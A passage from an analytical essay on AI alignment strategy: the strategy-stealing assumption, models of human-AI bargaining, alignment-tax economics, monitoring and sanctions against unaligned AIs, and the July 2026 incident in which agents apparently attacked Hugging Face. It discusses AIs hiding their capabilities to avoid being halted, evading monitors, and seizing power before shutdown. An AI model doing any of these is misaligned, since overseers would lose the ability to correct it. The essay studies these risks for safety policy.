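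Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest, among other things, developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with the competition, which is close to what Christiano wants from aligned AI. Competitive alignment would help owners, who could use capable AI without giving up control of it, but it would do nothing for people who own no AI or property.

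*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because workers who lose their wages can still vote, at least for a while, and they might force a halt in that time. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why people could fail to coordinate, but those reasons don't make failure certain.

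### A model of mutual need

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In the model, humans hold a share x of one unit of resources and the AI holds the remaining 1 − x. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1.

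The model's baseline is human welfare before AI arrives, and x_h is the share of resources that gives humans the same welfare afterward. With this formula, x_h is 1/s. If AI makes resources three times as productive, humans need a third of them to be as well off as before. At a hundred times, they need only 1%.

The AI produces κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources it keeps, as long as humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it uses. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. This fraction ranges from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them. The AI gives human welfare a weight of α relative to its own goal.

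If α is zero, the AI shares resources only to keep people useful. Their cooperation adds a fraction 1 − θ to what it can produce, so that is the most it will give up for them. Provided that x_h is also enough to keep people useful, both sides can do better than they would without each other only if

θ < 1 − x_h.

With x_h at one third, this is possible until the AI is two-thirds independent. The AI's capability, κ, doesn't change this limit, because greater capability increases what the AI produces with and without people in the same proportion. Even when the condition holds, humans may get less than x_h. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if cooperation broke down, and a strong AI might be able to reduce that to very little.

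Humans can also gain leverage by threatening to harm the AI's interests. If the AI doesn't need them at all, it will leave them better off than they were before AI only if it would lose more than a fraction x_h of its maximum output in a breakdown. Otherwise, they have to rely on it caring about them. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, α must exceed κ/(κ + s/e). With s = 3, this threshold is about 0.48 when κ is 1 and 0.99 when κ is 100. These numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs, but with any fixed units, the threshold approaches 1 as κ grows and s stays the same.

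Mohseni then considers several AIs that each decide how much to give humans, assuming that they grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If even one AI with some resources has an α at or below the threshold, the human share falls to x_h or lower in a finite time. An unaligned AI with 1% of the resources is enough to start this decline. The AIs that care most do the giving, so they grow more slowly, while the one that keeps everything gains a growing share of the total.

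The human share may not fall to zero, but x_h could be a very small share of a rich world's resources. If it were 1%, people could live as well as they did before AI but have almost no say in the future, because the baseline measures welfare rather than the influence that the strategy-stealing assumption is about.

However, the proof assumes that only the AIs accumulate resources and that humans use up whatever they receive, so this is the saving problem in another form. The humans in the 99-to-1 case own their resources and can have aligned AI reinvest for them. If they do, this result doesn't apply, but it becomes more relevant if they spend most of what they earn.

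Sanctions can also stop unaligned AIs from spreading. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10% of their resources, and monitors catch 30% of unaligned AIs and confiscate half of what each one has. The unaligned AIs lose 15% on average, more than the 10% that aligned AIs give up, so their share shrinks. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss is 7.5% and the unaligned AIs spread. If the AIs themselves do the monitoring and only the aligned ones report what they find, the catch rate falls as the unaligned share grows. With a catch rate that starts at 30%, unaligned AIs take over once they hold more than a third of the resources. If they start with 1%, humans have a wide margin, unless more capable AIs are much harder to catch.

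The model is also a reason to doubt that owners would notice in time. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI may gain by hiding its abilities, as long as it values continuing to run, it loses little by hiding, and such AIs are fairly rare. Mohseni therefore advises against halting an AI because of its capability alone.

Several of the assumptions are disputable. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less, bargain more effectively and suffer relatively less from anything humans can do to it. The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect also requires the AI's goals to be insatiable, meaning that the value the AI gets from another unit of resources keeps growing relative to the value humans get. Mohseni tested this assumption on 16,384 combinations of parameters.

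| What keeps humans better off than before AI | If the AI's goals are insatiable | If they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone (α can be 0) | 36.8% of cases | 36.8% |
| Some alignment (α below 0.9) | 21.1% | 63.2% |
| Near-perfect alignment (α from 0.9 to 0.9999) | 41.9% | none |

In the remaining 0.2% of cases with insatiable goals, even an α of 0.9999 wasn't enough. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but they show how much depends on how easily the AI's goals are satisfied. The requirement also weakens if human productivity keeps pace with AI. If s always equals κ, the threshold stays at about 0.73 however capable the AI becomes.

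An AI's dependence on people may benefit only some of them. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut each other until the seller gets no more than it would have without a deal. Ninety-nine competing groups could therefore have less leverage than one group that controls all the chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI needs. They stay better off than before AI until it is 92% independent, even if it doesn't care about them. For the other 95% to be better off when the AI is only half independent, it must care about them with an α of 0.81. The gap arises because the example assumes that the 95% bargain less effectively and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the small group in both respects, they wouldn't need the AI to care about them at that point either.

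## Deciding whether low cost should bind alignment research

Several failures on Christiano's list would remain even if aligning an AI didn't make it any less competitive. A method with no such penalty wouldn't stop an AI from threatening to destroy the world, and it wouldn't give property to people who live on wages. Researchers who work only on reducing the alignment tax could therefore succeed and still leave humans exposed to these failures. They might also reject a safe method because it made AI slightly less competitive than they wanted, although humans with 99% of the resources could have tolerated the disadvantage.

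Wei Dai noted in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* that people could instead rely on one safe project having a decisive lead, or on an agreement among governments.

### Three routes and what they need

| Route | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap alignment for everyone | A method that works on the best available AI and costs its users almost nothing | Researchers don't find one in time, or unaligned AI wins by means that humans can't copy |
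| A decisive lead for one safe project | Enough time to align its AI and then stop everyone else | Rivals are too close, or the project misuses its power |
| Agreement among governments | Broad membership, reliable inspection and penalties that deter | Someone cheats or stays out, or the enforcers become oppressive |

An alignment method that keeps AI competitive requires the least cooperation among developers, because each can adopt it alone without falling behind. Such a method is also the hardest for researchers to find, and it may not exist.

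A project with a decisive lead can accept an alignment method that halves its growth, because once it has stopped its rivals, growing more slowly no longer puts it at a disadvantage. But Christiano expects early developers to have little room to slow down, and every project that tries for such a lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. If one succeeds, everyone else has to hope that the people in charge will use their power well.

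Governments that agree on rules can also accept alignment methods that bring large losses. If every developer accepts the same 50% loss, none falls behind the others. But some developers may cheat or stay outside the agreement, and they gain more from doing so when the loss is larger.

### What a cheap method saves

Suppose developers differ in how much capability they would give up for safety, with their limits spread evenly between 0 and 20%. Suppose also that inspectors confiscate half the resources of any developer they catch using unaligned AI. A developer who cares only about resources will then use aligned AI if the alignment tax is less than half the chance of being caught using unaligned AI.

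| Alignment tax | Developers who pay it voluntarily | Detection rate that deters the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | above 2% |
| 5% | 75% | above 10% |
| 10% | 50% | above 20% |
| 20% | almost none | above 40% |

If the tax were 60%, even certain detection wouldn't deter a selfish developer, because the penalty would be smaller than the saving. So a method with a low tax makes an agreement much easier to enforce and leaves fewer developers to police. It also saves time, because governments may need years to negotiate an agreement, but a developer can adopt a method with no tax as soon as researchers publish it.

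People who reject the symmetry argument still have a reason to want aligned AI to stay competitive. Suppose careless developers would build 18 unaligned AIs and malicious people would build two. If each AI has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%. If all the careless developers align their AIs because a new method lets them do so without added expense or lost performance, the chance falls to about 10%. This benefit doesn't depend on whether humans can copy an unaligned AI's strategy.

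The constraint applies only to the cost of using a method, so it allows expensive research to find one. In a December 2022 discussion published by the AI company Conjecture, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour expected 1 to 5% and doubted that even a larger sum would achieve much, because funders find it hard to tell useful alignment work from the rest.

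The alignment tax could be negligible even with 50% spent on research, if developers shared the expense and the resulting method cost almost nothing to use. A developer that paid for all the research itself would fall behind while doing it, which is a reason to fund such work jointly or with public money.

### Do the exceptions overwhelm the rule?

Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true", but he thinks it is close enough to the truth that people can act on it and then consider each possible failure as a separate risk. A commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* accepted much the same list of failures but concluded that the assumption is almost entirely false and not worth anyone's time. The commenter stressed that unaligned AI could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans, while humans would be quarrelling and held back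 by laws, customs and taboos.

Readers of Christiano's post could record how likely they thought the assumption was to be a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 visible answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four are above 50%. Because the respondents were forum readers who chose to answer, the poll is better evidence of how contested the claim is than of whether it is true. Hubinger, who nominated the post for a review of the best writing of 2019, valued it because he thought the ways the assumption fails help identify the problems people need to solve.

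Christiano's approximation can hold despite many exceptions that each cause a limited, one-time loss, but not despite many that each risk catastrophe. Suppose humans have 99 units of resources and the AI has 1. If ten failures each take 5% of humans' remaining resources, humans keep about 59 units, which is still 98% of the total if the AI loses nothing. If each failure instead has an independent 5% chance of taking everything humans have, their expected share falls to about 59%.

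Critics of the assumption also describe a simple game in which a player surrenders despite having the same options as its rival. Player A values its own victory at 3, a victory by B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of victory. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

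B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. A therefore expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, and B wins without either side taking a risk. A has no alignment tax and moves first, but it loses because it minds the disaster more than B does.

However, A surrenders only because it values B's victory at more than 1.8. If humans consider a universe full of paperclips nearly worthless, they will press the button and accept a 40% chance of disaster rather than surrender to a paperclip maximizer. This is still a bad result, and a better alignment method wouldn't change it. An agreement that removed the button would leave A with an even chance of winning and nobody able to cause the disaster.

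### Safe methods that cost something

Developers can do a lot of good with methods that would fail a strict competitiveness requirement. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines a solution without requiring that it let people compete with extremely incautious rivals. He also doesn't require a solution to stay safe for ever more powerful AI, or to prevent loss of control for all time. People might get some benefits of superintelligent AI without building superintelligent agents, and he is willing to give up other benefits for safety.

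For example, a country might use AI to design vaccines and check software but forbid it to run companies. This would be a bad strategy in a close race, since a rival's AI could run companies around the clock. It could be a very good strategy for humans who hold 99% of the resources and need a few years to find something better.

The performance loss from a safety method can also shrink after people start using it, as it did when researchers improved the safety training of reasoning models. If they had rejected all such training because an early version halved a model's scores, they wouldn't have found the versions that lower scores less.

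Another reason to accept some loss of capability is that people give more authority to an AI they trust. Suppose method P doesn't reduce an AI's capability but gives users no way to check whether the AI is aligned, so they approve each of its important decisions themselves. Method Q reduces capability by 10% but lets users check alignment reliably, so they let the AI act alone. The AI aligned using Q will probably achieve more, because it doesn't have to wait for approval. Researchers who compared only the two AIs' capabilities would wrongly choose P.

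### A small tax or a limit on capability

People sometimes call an alignment method uncompetitive because it adds a few per cent to costs, and sometimes because of a very different fault, that it stops working when AI becomes capable enough. Some added cost may be unavoidable, since keeping people involved in decisions is slower and more expensive than leaving them out. But if a method stops working above some level of capability, an unaligned AI above that level can devise and carry out plans that an aligned AI can't, however much time or computing power the aligned AI's owners give it.

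Suppose humans start with 99 units of resources and the AI with 1. The AI's resources double every year. Humans' resources do too, except where noted in the table.

| Effect of the alignment method | Humans' share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| One-time loss of 50% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Growth of 90% a year | 98.7% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
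| No growth after year 3 | 96.1% | 43.6% | 2.4% |

The method with the capability limit is fully competitive for three years, so it would look like the best of the four if tested in that period. In the discussion Conjecture published, Christiano described how developers could make this mistake. If they use human judgments to train AI not to seize power, the training may work until the AI surpasses the people judging it, then fail. He recommended looking for methods that have no particular reason to break down just when failure becomes catastrophic.

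An alignment method with a capability limit can still be useful if AI below that limit is good enough to help find the next method. Hubinger and colleagues hope their predictive models will do this. In the table's example, humans have about three and a half years after their growth stops before their share falls below 90%, and about six and a half before the AI catches up. Whether that is enough time to find the next method depends on how quickly AI can do alignment research and how soon people start.

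### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano's reply to many of the failures is that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, for example by seizing its money and cutting off its supplies, so the majority doesn't have to copy an unaligned AI.

This reply weakens the demand that aligned AI stay competitive. To copy a rival's strategy, the humans' AI must be about as good as the rival at everything that wins influence. A considerably weaker AI might be able to stop the rival, because it would only have to find the rival and shut it down, and would have 99 times the rival's resources.

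But humans can respond with overwhelming force only if they know that the rival exists, agree to act, and reach it before it can do serious damage. An unaligned AI that looks like an ordinary company could prevent all three for years. It could also strike first, and a response afterward would not save the people it had killed. The argument from symmetry doesn't show whether humans would succeed, so anyone who relies on this reply needs separate evidence about detection and enforcement.

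Some unaligned AIs may reveal themselves early by acting while they are still weaker than humanity. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might do this. It may expect its developers to shut it down or replace it within months, so a small chance of success is better than none. It may want something much less than control of the world, or it may overestimate its own strength.

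Early failures would give people a warning and a chance to practise, but they would be dangerous in large numbers. If 50 AIs acted early and each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would succeed. The AIs that act early are also the impatient or mistaken ones, so a good record of stopping them is weak evidence that people could stop an AI that is willing to wait.

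### When good AI can't defend against bad AI

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and defenders may lack resources. People may not trust a good AI enough to let it do what defence requires. In some cases, the only effective defence may be to prevent the bad AI from existing.

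The lack of trust would handicap aligned AI even if it were technically as competitive as unaligned AI. Suppose an aligned AI discovers that a foreign data centre is running an unaligned one and asks for permission to disable it. The aligned AI's owners don't know whether the warning is accurate, or whether the attack would be legal or start a war. They might reasonably spend a month deciding, while the unaligned AI can act without anyone's permission. A method that made alignment easy to verify would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't settle the legal and diplomatic questions.

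Byrnes considers it unlikely that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options that remain may be extreme:

- **Forcibly preventing all AGI.** The alignment tax then matters only to those who evade the ban, but enforcers have to find every one of them, and the ban has to last until someone solves the problem.
- **Letting friendly AI defend the world without human control.** It could act immediately, but people would have no way to correct it if they had made a mistake in building it.
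- **Building defences on a massive scale.** People would stay in control, but the defences could be extremely expensive and would have to work against attacks that nobody has seen.

If Byrnes is right about attack and defence, an alignment method that makes AI 1% less competitive instead of 10% won't save the humans in the 99-to-1 case from an unaligned AI that already exists. It would still help prevent careless developers from building one. His pessimism about coordination is harder to assess, because banning AGI by force would itself require a lot of coordination unless one country or project had the power to do it alone.

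### The danger of controlling competition

Measures like these would give somebody enormous power. In his talk, Carlsmith considered limits on the values people may build into new agents, and on growth, reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compared such limits to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

He doubted that such control could last long. The controllers would have to foresee new kinds of competitor, settle conflicts in their own ranks and cope with surprises. They would also have to keep their values from drifting while still being able to learn. Selection happens at many levels, inside organizations as well as between them, and it isn't clear what stopping all of it would mean.

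Control might also be less wise and restrained than people who argue for limits usually imagine. Carlsmith warned that it could be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, like a guild that keeps out newcomers so that its members needn't improve. A single world culture might stop experimenting and never discover its mistakes.

A member of his audience proposed a narrower rule allowing all values except the locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem becomes easier if only a small range of values is dangerous, but he thought people would first have to go through all the other ways strategy-stealing can fail. He still favoured some limits, and added that people may need similar controls anyway to prevent deliberate cruelty or the spread of technologies that could destroy everything.

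A low alignment tax reduces this danger because it reduces how much anyone has to control. The inspectors in the earlier example need to catch only one cheat in fifty if the tax is 1%, but two in five if it is 20%, and catching that many probably means watching far more of what people do with computers.

### What happened in 2026

In the 2022 discussion that Conjecture published, Christiano made forecasts about delay that recent events can begin to test. He expected concern to slow AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario with severe danger. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons. He also expected alarming evidence to persuade the leading companies, whose main objection to slowing down was that existing AI posed very little risk.

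Alarming evidence arrived in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had more confidence in its safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

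The companies responded, as Christiano expected. The August pauses lasted weeks, well short of three months, although OpenAI set no end date for the September pause. Each company also acted alone, and a company that pauses alone bears an alignment tax that its rivals don't.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back its models. According to Semafor, the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for competitive alignment predicts that a cautious company will behave this way.

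On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. Coordinating the pace is harder because no company can do it alone, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

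Governments have mostly agreed to talk and to encourage oversight. On 25 September the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. Four days later, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

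These events make modest inspection look more achievable than a shared limit on AI development. Even inspectors with a low detection rate could support an alignment tax of a few per cent if governments let them impose penalties. No agreement reached by early October 2026 would support a tax of 20%.

### Which findings would justify which standard

| Finding | Standard it supports |
|---|---|
| Leading developers are level, and nobody can reliably detect unaligned AI | Near-zero cost |
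| The loss from alignment compounds quickly or grows with capability | Near-zero cost |
| The loss is one-time, and people using aligned AI hold a large majority of resources | Bounded cost |
| A more expensive method lets people verify their AI and give it more authority | Bounded cost |
| The method has a capability limit, but AI below the limit can help find a better method | Bounded cost for a limited time |
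| A small group could destroy far more than it owns | Agreement first |
| No known method works on the most capable AI at any price | Agreement first |

Several of these findings could be true together. If a small group can destroy the world, humans need an agreement to prevent that even if alignment costs little, though a low cost would help them enforce it. If the leading developers are evenly matched and no low-cost method exists, they can accept a bounded cost only if they all do, so they need an agreement before they can use a costlier method.

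When the loss slows growth, people can compare the time they have with the time they need. Suppose the AI's resources double every year. If humans' resources grow by 90% a year, their share takes about 47 years to fall from 99% to 90%, but if they grow by only 50%, it takes about eight years. Humans who start with 60% lose their majority after about eight years at 90% growth, and after 17 months at 50%. If governments needed ten years to set up reliable inspection, humans with 99% could accept a method that lets their resources grow by 90% a year, but humans with 60% would need one that slows growth less.
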